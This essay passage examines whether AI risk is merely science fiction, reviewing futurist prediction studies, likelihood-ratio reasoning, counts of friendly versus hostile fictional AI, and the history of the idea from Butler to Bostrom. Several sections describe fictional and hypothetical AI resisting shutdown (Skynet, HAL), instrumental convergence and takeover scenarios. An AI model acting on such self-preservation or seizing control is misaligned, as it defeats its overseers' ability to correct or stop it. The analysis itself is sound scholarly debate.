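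The fullest study grew out of an objection to an argument by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy, that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. The economist Tyler Cowen asked how good past thinkers had been at predicting the future, not counting those who are famous for being right. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes how Karnofsky then asked the consultancy Arb Research to look at Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. He chose them because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, a reputation they earned by entertaining readers, and he did not search for authors who had predicted especially well or badly.

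Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and excluded their fiction. It searched the files for predictions, dropped those unrelated to technology, and paid contractors to help score the rest. Karnofsky's summary covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Where a writer gave no date, Arb used that writer's average.

| | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share correct, ignoring ambiguous | Correct among difficult predictions |
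|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

Karnofsky rounds these to about half for Asimov and Clarke and about 35% for Heinlein. He was most impressed by Asimov, who predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents and books on a phone's screen. But Asimov also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke's correct predictions were often that progress would be fairly unexciting, and Karnofsky found many of Heinlein's too obvious to deserve credit. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech 2022), the report on the study, describes the writers as not great but not terrible either.

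Karnofsky wanted a result that would justify taking forecasts about AI seriously, but his design is fair, and Arb published its data and offered to pay for corrections. Choosing the Big Three may still bias the results slightly toward success, because a writer whose imagined future looked ridiculous by 1980 was less likely to stay in that group.

Wells did even better in the judgment of one admirer, the retired federal analyst Paul Crabtree. According to a summary of his article in The Wilson Quarterly, Crabtree found that about 80% of the dozens of predictions in *Anticipations*, Wells's 1901 book of forecasts, were at least partly right and 60% were "extremely accurate". Wells expected machines to dominate war, and he expected people to travel in independent road vehicles while railways carried the heavy freight. But he mentioned the airplane only in a footnote, and he thought the New York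 region would grow to 40 million people, about twice the real figure. He also seems not to have considered that women might go to work in nearly the same numbers as men. His score is hard to compare with Asimov's because Wells is famous partly for having been right, and Cowen warned against studying writers for that reason.

### Difficulty and scoring

These percentages don't mean much unless we know how hard the predictions were. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were that probably impossible things, such as time travel, would not happen. He also wrote in one place that we would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it, so one of those predictions was sure to be right.

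Arb tried to allow for this by rating each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something people already generally knew, to 5, for a prescient guess with no trend behind it. The predictions in the table's last column scored 4 or 5. Asimov and Clarke did better on these than on their easier predictions, but the numbers are small, so this may be chance. Hindsight may also have raised the ratings of predictions that came true, since a detailed guess looks more prescient to someone who knows the outcome. Karnofsky disagreed when Arb lowered the difficulty rating of Clarke's prediction that satellites would let people contact their friends anywhere on Earth.

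Vague predictions cause as much trouble. Asimov's share of correct predictions ranges from 35% if all the ambiguous cases count as wrong to 56% if they all count as right. Readers also disputed individual marks. In 1949, eight years before the first satellite, Heinlein wrote that space travel would arrive in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this wrong because he was describing a future in which frail elderly aunts retire to the Moon, so it took him to mean travel for ordinary people. Arb had also marked him right for predicting that a giant electronic brain would control all aircraft, but agreed to change this to ambiguous when a reader complained that it was a complete miss.

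In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer repeated part of Arb's work by having language models find and score the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov. The models were inconsistent about how many predictions the article contained, and one found anywhere from 6 to 17 on different runs. In a typical run with a more consistent model, 10 predictions matched Arb's, and 7 of those got the same score. Where the scores differed, the model's were generally harsher, even though Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring them closer to Arb's.

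The widest disagreement concerns the futurist Ray Kurzweil. His admirers put his accuracy at 86%, counting 127 of 147 predictions as correct or nearly so. A blogger who went through the list they cited put it at 7%. Karnofsky reports that another project scored Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 and found about as many true as false. Among his predictions for 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one.

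The same blogger graded other people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, to avoid picking them by reputation. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom the blogger added from memory, scored 100%. Caplan mostly made conservative predictions and bet against other people's bad ones. His perfect score is an achievement, but he answered easier questions than Kaku did.

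### Why a hit rate settles nothing

Even if everyone agreed on which depicted developments came true, we could not tell from the hit rate whether a story is evidence. In an invented example, 100 of 1,100 possible developments came true and 1,000 did not.

| | Came true | Did not come true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some story depicted it | 60 | 500 | 560 |
| No story depicted it | 40 | 500 | 540 |
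| Total | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

Space flight belongs in the top left box, for developments that fiction depicted and that came true. Death rays belong in the top right, for depicted developments that haven't come true, if we judge strictly. The transistor belongs in the box for developments that came true without appearing in a story. Examples are hardest to find for the last box, which covers things that no one wrote about and that never happened.

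Of the 560 developments that appeared in stories, 60 came true, which is a hit rate of 10.7%. A skeptic could fairly say that nearly nine tenths of this science fiction never happened. But only 100 of all 1,100 developments came true. That base rate is 9.1%, so the depicted ones did slightly better than average. Writers depicted 60% of the true developments and 50% of the false ones, and the likelihood ratio is

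0.60 / 0.50 = 1.2.

Someone who gives a claim a 10% chance of being true should therefore raise that to 11.8% on learning that a story depicts it, even though most depicted developments have not come true.

The ratio can also be worked out from the odds:

likelihood ratio = odds that a depicted development comes true / odds that any development on the list comes true.

Here that is 60/500 divided by 100/1,000, which is 1.2 again. The hit rate gives only the numerator. Keeping the same 560 stories and changing only the number of false developments that no writer depicted shows how much the denominator matters.

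| False developments on the list | Hit rate | Base rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10.7% | 14.3% | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 10.7% | 9.1% | 1.2 |
| 2,000 | 10.7% | 4.8% | 2.4 |

A story counts against a claim in the first row and in favor of it in the last, although both rows have the same stories and just as many came true. In every row, most of what science fiction depicts never happens and some of it does, so neither fact is a reason to change one's mind about AI risk.

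The real studies have the same problem. If the encyclopedia's dozen to one were an exact count, a story would be fairly strong evidence in a field where only one idea in a hundred works out, with a ratio of about 8, but the ratio would be 1/3 where one idea in five works out. Karnofsky raises this difficulty when he asks whether getting half one's predictions right is any better than writing down things that might happen and flipping a coin. If half of the things Asimov might have written down were going to happen anyway, his predicting something was slight evidence against it, with a ratio of 0.79. If only one in twenty was going to happen, the ratio was about 15. Karnofsky read the predictions and judged that they were hard. That is a reasonable approach, but the conclusion then rests on his judgment rather than on the 44%.

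### The sample that would answer the question

To measure the ratio, researchers would need to list developments, including ones that failed, without looking at fiction, and only then search for stories that depict them. Technovelgy and the HSE database cannot supply the list because everything in them comes from a story, so they omit the bottom row of the table, the developments that no story depicted.

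Old nonfiction forecasts would be a practical place to start. In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, the professional futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener made a long series of predictions, and a 2002 paper that Karnofsky cites judged about 45% of them accurate. Someone could search science fiction published before 1967 for every forecast in the book, right or wrong. If stories had depicted 80% of the forecasts that came true and 80% of those that failed, the ratio would be 1. The list would leave out whatever Kahn and Wiener thought too silly to mention, but for that reason it would show what a story adds for someone who already knows that serious people expected the development.

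The people searching for stories should not know which forecasts came true, or they will look harder for ones about the successes. They would also have to decide in advance how closely a story must match a forecast, so that they don't later count a death ray as a laser. Language models could do much of the reading, as they did for Maibakh.

The study would have to be large, because with the 1,100 developments in the example, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 1.0 to about 1.4. An average over all technologies could also mislead readers about AI risk, because writers treat dramatic and dull subjects differently. The most common purpose of the devices in Maibakh's database is waging war with advanced or autonomous weapons. A fair test for AI risk would compare it with other dramatic claims, including ones that proved false. If writers have depicted nearly all of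 those claims, true and false alike, the ratio will be close to 1.

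## Fiction depicts friendly AI as well as hostile AI

AI risk can be compared with the opposite dramatic claim, that advanced AI will be safe and make human life much better. Writers have imagined helpful machines for nearly three thousand years. The University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* cites the *Iliad*, in which the lame god Hephaestus forges women out of gold to help him around his workshop. In a Greek epic of about 300 BCE, a bronze giant called Talos guards Europa on the island of Crete. But the word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which artificial servants rise up against their masters.

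Modern fiction has famous machines of both kinds. Besides Skynet, the best-known hostile one is probably HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), which kills most of its crew. Isaac Asimov disliked treating every artificial being as a monster, and gave his robots three laws: they must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders unless doing so breaks the first law, and must protect themselves unless doing so breaks either of the other two. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, point out that the laws are a narrative device, and that the plots of most of the stories in *I, Robot* depend on behavior nobody could have predicted from them. Asimov's robots are therefore good examples of friendly machines, but they don't show that his laws would work as safety rules.

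In Osamu Tezuka's Japanese comic *Astro Boy*, a robot boy protects people. Data, an android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, is loyal and wants to be more human, although his twin is evil. Iain M. Banks's Culture novels depict a rich interstellar society run by machines called Minds. The Minds are far more intelligent than the humans who live among them, and they mostly treat them very well.

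*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works, some of them nonfiction, and identifies four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer lives | Losing one's identity |
| A life free of work | Becoming redundant |
| Machines that fulfill one's desires | People no longer needing one another |
| Power over others | Machines turning against us |

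AI risk belongs in the last row. The hope paired with it, power over others, is an odd counterpart because it benefits only those who hold the power. The categories also do not show how often writers depict the hope rather than the fear.

### Counting the villains

People who have counted friendly and hostile portrayals of AI in fiction usually report a more even split than is commonly assumed. The common impression is that hostile portrayals far outnumber friendly ones, as in the title of DW's *Why AI is almost always the bad guy in movies* (2025).

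The largest count, Stat Significant's newsletter article *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies*, used a model trained to process more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries. AI was the villain about half the time, a share that had stayed steady for seventy years. Oliveira and Yadollahi examined 34 popular films and franchises with sociable robots. The robots tended to be either extremely good company or violent, and good company was slightly more common.

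*Does cinema form the future of robotics?* (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021) lists 108 robots from 134 films. Of the 59 that worked as servants or assistants, 49 (83%) stayed loyal. That figure leaves out robots built as soldiers, and the *Terminator* films alone supply six of the 108 robots. Nearly all the films were in English, and the researchers regretted having no Japanese animation.

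With help from Japanese critics and writers, Osawa and colleagues chose 115 fictional AIs, including 55 from Japanese works and 52 from American ones. Two experts rated how friendly each AI was to humans on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Kind of AI | Number | Average friendliness |
|---|---|---|
| Simple machines | 18 | 0.58 |
| Humanlike characters | 46 | 0.84 |
| Helpers such as ships and cars | 26 | 0.56 |
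| Networks that run facilities | 25 | 0.82 |

The average for all 115 is about 0.73. HAL is classed as a helper and Skynet as a network, so Skynet is an exception in its own group. But the experts wanted variety and unusual features, so their list does not show what a reader would find by picking books at random.

Two other studies suggest a less favorable picture of AI in fiction. Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, used software to sort the synopses of 113 films by vocabulary. Of the text that the software could classify, 27% fell into a class they named "antagonist" and 22% into a class they named "support". The antagonist class, whose typical words include "door", "truck" and "pistol", comes mainly from *Terminator* films, and the support class comes mainly from *Star Wars*, so the percentages partly reflect the length of those two franchises' synopses.

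In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had a language model recall moments when a fictional machine made an important decision, and asked three people which decisions they would want. The machines had done what people wanted only 21.2% of the time. But that figure rests on six works, which include *The Terminator*, *2001* and *R.U.R.* One of the six is Bostrom's nonfiction book *Superintelligence*, the source of a machine that turns everything into paperclips.

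The AI risk claim is about what happens to humanity, and none of these studies counts that. The loyal robots in *Star Wars* never become powerful enough to decide anyone's future except their friends'. HAL commits murder, but Earth is unharmed. If someone counted outcomes for the world, hostile AI might well outnumber friendly AI, because films show ruined Earths far more often than societies like the Culture.

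### The parity argument

If appearing in fiction counted against a claim, it would count against safe, helpful AI as well as catastrophic AI, because fiction contains both. This parity argument applies to people who dismiss the danger as science fiction while expecting AI to cure diseases and free everyone from work.

Suppose someone assigns probabilities to three possible futures. She gives 10% to a hostile outcome, in which advanced AI escapes human control and does catastrophic harm, 60% to a benign one, in which it stays safe and transforms life for the better, and 30% to a middle one, in which it turns out to be a useful technology with ordinary faults. She then halves the probability of any outcome she thinks fiction discredits and rescales so that the total is 100%.

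| What she halves | Hostile | Benign | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| All three | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Hostile and benign | 7.7% | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| Hostile only | 5.3% | 63.2% | 31.6% |

Halving the weights of all three outcomes would leave their probabilities unchanged. If she halves only the two dramatic outcomes, hostile and benign, the weights become 5, 30 and 30, which add up to 65. The probability of the hostile outcome then falls from 10% to 7.7%, and that of the benign outcome falls from 60% to about 46%. The benign outcome is still six times as likely as the hostile one.

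A harsher discount, dividing the weights of the two dramatic outcomes by ten, lowers the probability of the hostile one to 2.7% and the benign one to 16.2%. Only the last row of the table makes the hostile outcome less likely and the benign one more likely. To justify that row, she needs a reason to treat the two differently, and their appearance in fiction can't be that reason because both appear in it.

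The discount also does very little when one of the two dramatic outcomes is almost certain to happen, because they cannot then both be improbable. If she had started with 14% hostile, 84% benign and 2% in the middle, halving the first two and rescaling the total to 100% would leave the hostile outcome at 13.7%.

A skeptic who expects neither catastrophe nor paradise can escape this argument only if the middle outcome is absent from fiction. She could then consistently accept the third row, in which the middle outcome gains 16 points, as what she believed all along. But fiction depicts the middle outcome too. Frederik Pohl's joymaker, a fictional device from 1965, was close to a smartphone. If she discounts the middle outcome because it appears in fiction, she is back at the second row, where nothing changes.

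Another reply is that hostile portrayals are more common and so deserve a larger discount. If she cut the hostile outcome to a third of its weight and the benign and middle outcomes to half of theirs, the weights would be 3.3, 30 and 15, and the probability of the hostile outcome would fall to 6.9%. If the middle outcome kept its full weight, that probability would fall to 5.3%.

This reply works only if hostile stories outnumber friendly ones and a claim becomes less likely when more stories depict it. The counts of characters do not show that there are more hostile stories. If there are more because hostile AI makes for better drama, their number is not evidence about AI.

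### Present harms that appeared in stories first

The same demand for consistency applies to people who call future dangers science fiction and want to focus on the harm AI does now. The post *Current AI harms are also sci-fi* lists present harms that writers had already depicted. In the 1958 story "Thing of Beauty", a man enters a machine's drawing in an art competition under a false name and wins. In 2022, an image made with the program Midjourney won a blue ribbon at the Colorado State Fair, and, as in the story, the judges did not realize that a machine had made it.

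Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World", also from 1958, anticipates predictive policing, the use of software to forecast where crime will occur. A computer called Multivac warns of a murder, and officials put a man under house arrest for a crime he knows nothing about. The predicted probability of the crime then goes up.

The post's third example, the 1953 comic "Judgment Day", is weaker. In it, an astronaut refuses a planet admission to a galactic alliance because its robots discriminate by the color of their outer casing. The story is about racism among people, with robots standing in for them, and has little to do with software that treats job applicants unfairly. One reader also objected that machine art is not a harm.

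Two good examples are enough to disprove the rule that anything in fiction can be ignored. But as another reader replied, few critics hold that rule. Most mean that there is no evidence for the danger outside stories.

### Whether AI risk is like *The Terminator*

The argument so far has assumed that films depict the AI risk claim, but many people who believe the claim deny this. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that AI risk doesn't look much like *The Terminator*, and that stories about robots that come to hate humanity had damaged work on the problem. In a 2018 interview with Yudkowsky, the podcaster Sam Harris granted that armies of robots were possible, but called the idea of spontaneously malicious machines a "cartoon fear".

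The pseudonymous writer skluug collected these remarks and argued that they get the Terminator films wrong, because Skynet does not hate anyone. In the first film, a character explains that Skynet came to see all people as a threat. In the second, its operators panic and try to switch it off, and it fights back. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL turns on its crew after they discuss disconnecting it, which it thinks would endanger the mission.

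This is close to what AI researchers call instrumental convergence, the idea that machines with very different goals would share some intermediate aims. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not pursue the goal afterward. Some stories do have machines that hate people, as skluug admits, and *The Matrix* includes a speech comparing humanity to a plague.

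Sermanet and colleagues provide some evidence that hatred is an unusual motive. They had a language model label the reasons for bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works. Misinterpreted instructions accounted for 14.8%, conflicting goals for 11.9%, self-preservation for 5.1% and lack of empathy for 0.5%. Hatred was not among the ten most common reasons. However, the labels relied on the model's recall of the works, which was unreliable. For example, it labelled Skynet's motive as saving the planet.

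The same researchers think their results make the paperclip story unlikely. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro judged most of the proposed decisions as people did, and it recognized that nobody wants to be turned into paperclips. They infer that a machine clever enough to take over would also understand its instructions. But a machine could understand what people want and still pursue something else, and asking a model which answer is desirable tests only its understanding. The researchers say their results do not rule out the dangers of deception and hidden goals.

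The film and the claim differ in several ways that skluug accepts. Nobody expects time travel. The war in the film is fairly even, whereas a superintelligence might win easily, which would make the real danger worse than the film's. Some researchers also expect a different kind of disaster. The journalist Dylan Matthews wrote in Vox that AI catastrophe would not look like *The Terminator*, based on two scenarios by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In the second, AI systems that seek influence cause society to break down. Matthews took "influence" to mean persuasion, but Christiano replied that it included control of the military, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

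Skluug is right about Skynet's motive, but the conclusion that people write such stories because AI might really turn on humanity goes too far. Storytellers did not need a plausible technology to find that plot frightening. Osawa and colleagues trace it back to *Frankenstein* and to the golem of Jewish folklore, a clay servant that escapes its maker's control.

### How closely a story has to match

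Piper and skluug disagree less than they seem to, because they describe the film at different levels of detail. Whether a claim "appears in fiction" depends on how much detail the description includes.

| Description | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A machine harms someone | A large share of films about robots |
| AI escapes human control and does catastrophic harm | *The Terminator*, *The Matrix*, *R.U.R.* |
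| It does so after people try to switch it off | *Terminator 2* |
| It wins before anyone can resist | Hardly any film |
| It sends a cyborg back in time to kill a woman | *The Terminator* |

The AI risk claim is in the second row. Someone who uses that row to show that the claim is science fiction, and then uses the last row to show that science fiction is silly, has switched to a different claim partway through the argument. People who praise Hollywood's foresight make a similar switch when they match a real break-in to the first row and then credit the film with predicting the second.

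Comparisons in the parity argument should also be between scenarios described in similar detail, such as Skynet's war and the Culture, or catastrophic AI in general and safe AI in general. Comparing the full plot of *The Terminator* with a general hope that AI will be useful makes the danger look far less likely than the benefit, but only because the plot has more details that could turn out wrong.

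At the second row's level of detail, writers were almost certain to depict both the claim and its opposite, so the stories are hardly evidence for either. A match in the third row is more specific and could be better evidence that a writer had thought about how machines would behave. But audiences also find it easy to follow a villain fighting for its life, so the writer may not have had that insight. As for the fourth row, people who fear a defeat too quick to resist can hardly have taken that part of their belief from the movies.

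## Whether the AI risk claim came from fiction

The rest of the AI risk claim could still have come from stories, since machines turned on their makers in plays and novels long before anyone built a computer that could learn. Most of the people who developed the claim explained their reasoning in print, and several mentioned the stories they had in mind.

| Text | What its author took from fiction | Argument a reader can judge without the story |
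|---|---|---|
| Samuel Butler's letter (1863) | Nothing, as far as anyone knows | Machines improve much faster than living things |
| Butler's *Erewhon* (1872) | A setting for the letter | The same one |
| Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920) | It is fiction | None |
| Alan Turing's lecture (1951) | An illustration, and possibly the idea | Thinking machines would soon outstrip people |
| Norbert Wiener's article (1960) | Illustrations | A fast machine may pursue a purpose nobody wanted |
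| I. J. Good's paper (1965) | A precedent and an objection | A clever enough machine could design a cleverer one |
| Vernor Vinge's essay (1993) | Part of the idea | Good's argument |
| Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) | Illustrations | Almost any goal gives a machine reason to resist control |

### Butler's letter and the novel it became

The oldest text on the list is *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter Butler wrote to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he had got a copy of *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving in the colony and had published a dialogue about it in the same paper in 1862.

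Butler traces machines from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, an enormous steamship, and observes that they have developed far faster than animals or plants. He argues that people keep and improve the useful machines, which does for machines what natural selection does for animals. He says people are also giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that will serve the machines as intellect has served humanity. He concludes that people will eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expects the machines to treat us kindly, because they will need us to feed them, repair them and build new ones. Even so, he recommends destroying every machine immediately.

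A reader can dispute Butler's argument without referring to any story. Machines improved quickly because people kept improving them, which does not show that machines could ever do without people. Butler partly concedes this when he says that machines depend on us until they develop reproductive organs of their own.

In his 1901 preface to the revised edition of *Erewhon*, Butler says he wrote this letter before any other part of the novel. He expanded it for a London paper in 1865 and again for the novel, whose characters have destroyed their machines for fear of being replaced. The argument therefore appeared nine years before the story.

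It is less clear that Butler meant it. Soon after the novel appeared, he wrote to Darwin (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*) that the theory was "obviously absurd" and that he had developed it "for mere fun". He said he had wanted to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible, and that his real target was a work of theology from 1736. He was apologizing to a man he thought he might have offended, so he had a motive to play the idea down. But the letter in which he first proposed the idea doesn't read like a sober warning either, since it includes remarks on courtship between steam engines. Someone who wants to embarrass believers in AI risk would be more accurate saying that their idea began as a parody than that it began as science fiction.

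### Čapek and Turing

*R.U.R.* goes further than Butler: its artificial workers wipe out humanity instead of keeping it as a pet. Fiction did supply that idea. But a play can only show a revolt, so a spectator who wonders whether real machines would behave that way has to look elsewhere for reasons.

In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor says the idea that intelligent nonhuman minds would compete with humanity is obvious and very common, and that it has motivated stories of robot uprisings since Čapek's *R.U.R.* If the idea is that obvious, later thinkers could have had it independently of Čapek.

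Turing, who did as much as anyone to found computer science, cited Butler's novel *Erewhon* in a 1951 lecture. He assumed that thinking machines were possible and argued that they would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", which Muehlhauser (2012) includes in a timeline of ideas about AI risk. Turing then added that this would happen in the way *Erewhon* mentions, but his reasoning would be no weaker without the novel.

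Turing left it out of another broadcast from the same year. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes him as saying there that even if we could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, we should "feel greatly humbled". He compared the danger to being overtaken by pigs or rats, but said it was much closer.

Turing's early reading is better evidence for an origin in fiction. His mother recalled that he was particularly fond of *Erewhon* in his late teens, and thought it had possibly set him to think about building an intelligent machine. He also listed the novel's chapters on machines in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on whether machines can think. His mother was guessing about something that had happened nearly thirty years earlier, and her guess concerns why he wanted to build such a machine, not why he thought it would take control. Still,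 this is a real link between one of the field's founders and a novel, whose chapters on machines grew out of Butler's earlier letter about Darwin.

### Wiener's fairy tales

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) is a good place to check whether AI risk is only a story in technical language, because it refers to fiction repeatedly. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His article in *Science* mentions Butler's predictions twice, then the sorcerer's apprentice, the genie in the *Arabian Nights* and W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". In Jacobs's story, a man wishes on a talisman for £200, and an official from the factory where his son works brings him that sum because the machinery has killed the son.

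Wiener says that magic takes people literally in all the tales, but his evidence comes from IBM programs that learned to play checkers. After 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, they could beat the person who had programmed them. He took this to refute the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what people put in. Such machines also act faster than people can follow, so criticism of what they are doing may come too late to matter. If nobody can interrupt the machine in time, he concludes, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

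That conclusion does not depend on the tales. He gives two examples without magic. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he realized he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine trained on war games to decide when to launch missiles could win on points even though the country was lost, if the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted. Anyone who rejects the argument has to show that people could interrupt the machine in time or specify its purpose well enough.

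Later writers on AI risk seem to have reached some of the same conclusions without knowing the article. A post on the LessWrong forum, *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, expresses surprise at how closely parts of the article match what members had been discussing. This is weak evidence, since one member's surprise doesn't show what the others had read.

### Good, Vinge and Bostrom

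The statistician I. J. Good had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, so he may have heard the idea from him. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a research lecture Good gave at IBM in June 1959, said that once people had designed a good enough machine, they could set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Good thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

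Good (1965) made the reasoning explicit in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. The argument is weakest on how much better each new machine would be, since improvements might get harder to find and the process might stop. Yudkowsky later wrote a long technical paper that opens with Good's paragraph and treats the argument as a problem about growth rates.

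Good finds it curious that people so seldom make his point outside science fiction, and says it is sometimes worthwhile to take the genre seriously. So he knew that science fiction writers had made the point before him, although he does not say that he learned it from them. He also takes an objection from a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. If machines behaved this way, there would be no intelligence explosion. Good answers that the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment, which would not put it out of work.

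Vinge is the hardest case to classify, because he was both a computer scientist and a novelist. His 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* predicted that superhuman machines would end the human era, and quotes Good for the mechanism. But Vinge also says that science fiction writers may have felt the problem first. They wanted to write specific, believable stories about the future, and found that they could not imagine what would happen once something smarter than people was in charge. Writing fiction was therefore part of how the idea developed, though the writers' contribution was to discover that they could not tell such stories.

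By 2014 the idea was so familiar that *Machine Smart*, a review of *Superintelligence* in *Issues in Science and Technology*, said science fiction authors from Asimov to Vinge had explored it and "Now philosophers have their turn." Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with a fable about sparrows who look for an owl's egg before they know how to tame an owl, but his argument for the danger doesn't depend on the fable. The argument rests mainly on instrumental convergence, which would lead a machine to resist being switched off, as Skynet does, and on the claim that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal.

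### Stories first, arguments first, or machines first

One reading of this record is that the stories came first and thinkers then recast them as arguments. *R.U.R.* appeared 31 years before Turing's lecture. Fredric Brown's one-page story "Answer", in which technicians join all the computers in the universe into one, came out in 1954, five years before Good's lecture at IBM. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* describes Brown's story as foreshadowing scientists' present worries.

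Scholars have also traced the wider study of human extinction to fiction. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, begin their history of existential risk studies with speculative writers such as Lord Byron and Mary Shelley, whose 1826 novel *The Last Man* describes a plague that kills everyone but the narrator. They say that early exposure to such books has "undoubtedly been a strong personal influence on many scholars in the field". But they also trace the field to scientists who grew alarmed about nuclear weapons and the environment after 1945. In their section on fiction, the earliest example of a catastrophe caused by autonomous machines comes from Butler's letter, which had no plot or characters until he put it in a novel.

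The artist and researcher Dejan Grba is more hostile. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) argues that science fiction has inspired several generations of computer scientists and encourages them to speculate wildly about AI. That may well be true of the profession's enthusiasms. But Grba traces the idea of runaway AI from the mathematician John von Neumann, who considered and rejected it in the 1940s, through Good to Ray Kurzweil, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec and Vinge. Of these, only Vinge was known for his novels.

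The opposite reading is that arguments came first and stories popularized them. Butler's letter is the clearest example, and HAL and Skynet also arrived after Turing, Wiener and Good had made their arguments. Landau-Taylor, writing in *Palladium*, describes this as the usual order for fears that technology will destroy civilization. Intellectuals describe something that would be fatal if taken to its extreme, some of them vividly describe it happening soon, and then activists, journalists and fiction authors spread a simplified version. His example is pollution, which *The Limits to Growth* warned of in 1972 and which fiction popularized with wastelands full of toxic sludge. *R.U.R.* is an exception, because nobody had yet made a serious case about thinking machines for Čapek to simplify.

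It is also possible that stories and arguments were both responses to real machines. Butler had the *Great Eastern* in mind, Turing had helped to design some of the first computers, and Wiener knew of the checkers programs. Beard and Torres give a similar case from physics. The discovery of the second law of thermodynamics in the early 1850s led scientists to expect the sun to burn out. A geologist wrote about the frozen Earth in 1870, and H. G. Wells sent his time traveler to see it in 1895, but both could have taken the idea directly from the physics.

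This reading is doubtful because steam engines could not think and no machine in 1920 resembled Čapek's robots. An older common cause, people's fear of their servants, fits those cases better. That fear is as old as keeping servants, and "robot" comes from a Czech word for forced labor. Wiener himself compares intelligent machines to slaves. He says a master wants his slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but the two do not go together, and he supposes that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated duller Roman owners. Knowing about slavery could lead one writer to a robot uprising and another to an argument about controlling intelligent machines, without either borrowing from the other.

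Different parts of the AI risk claim have different origins. The idea that artificial servants will revolt comes mostly from stories. The worry about badly specified purposes resembles a fairy tale, but Wiener supported it with programs that existed at the time. Fiction had at least touched on the intelligence explosion before Good made an argument for it. Landau-Taylor adds that today's advocates mostly contributed the case that such machines are coming soon. He thinks that case is badly supported, but it is a claim about the current state of technology, so it could not have come from a 1920 play.

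### Who said it first and why people believe it now

Even a complete history of the idea would not show why any particular person believes it. The Greek philosopher Democritus taught that everything was made of atoms, more than two thousand years before anyone had good experimental evidence for them. A chemist today believes in atoms because of the experiments, and would still believe in them if Democritus had got the idea from a dream.

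To debunk a belief in this sense is to argue that it lacks support because its causes had no connection with the truth. A debunking argument about AI risk therefore has to address why people believe in it now. Čapek imagined the danger first, but that does not count against an engineer who has never heard of him and worries because of what she has seen models do. If a man believes in AI risk only because *The Terminator* frightened him as a child, the fact that Good argued for something similar in 1965 does not support his belief unless he reads the argument.

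Beard and Torres come closest to giving evidence about living people, because they write about what influenced scholars. But a book can lead people to a subject without determining what they conclude about it. Many astronomers presumably loved stories about Mars as children, yet they don't believe Mars has canals. The novels would support a debunking argument only if they explained why these scholars think extinction is likely, as well as why they chose to study it.

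The timing suggests that films alone don't explain the general public's fear of AI. Audiences had been watching murderous machines for decades, but Landau-Taylor dates the wide spread of the fear to the arrival of convincing chatbots, especially ChatGPT in 2022. If films had been enough, the fear should have spread in the 1980s. Films may still have determined what people pictured when the chatbots arrived, and that picture may make up most of the belief for someone who knows nothing else about AI.

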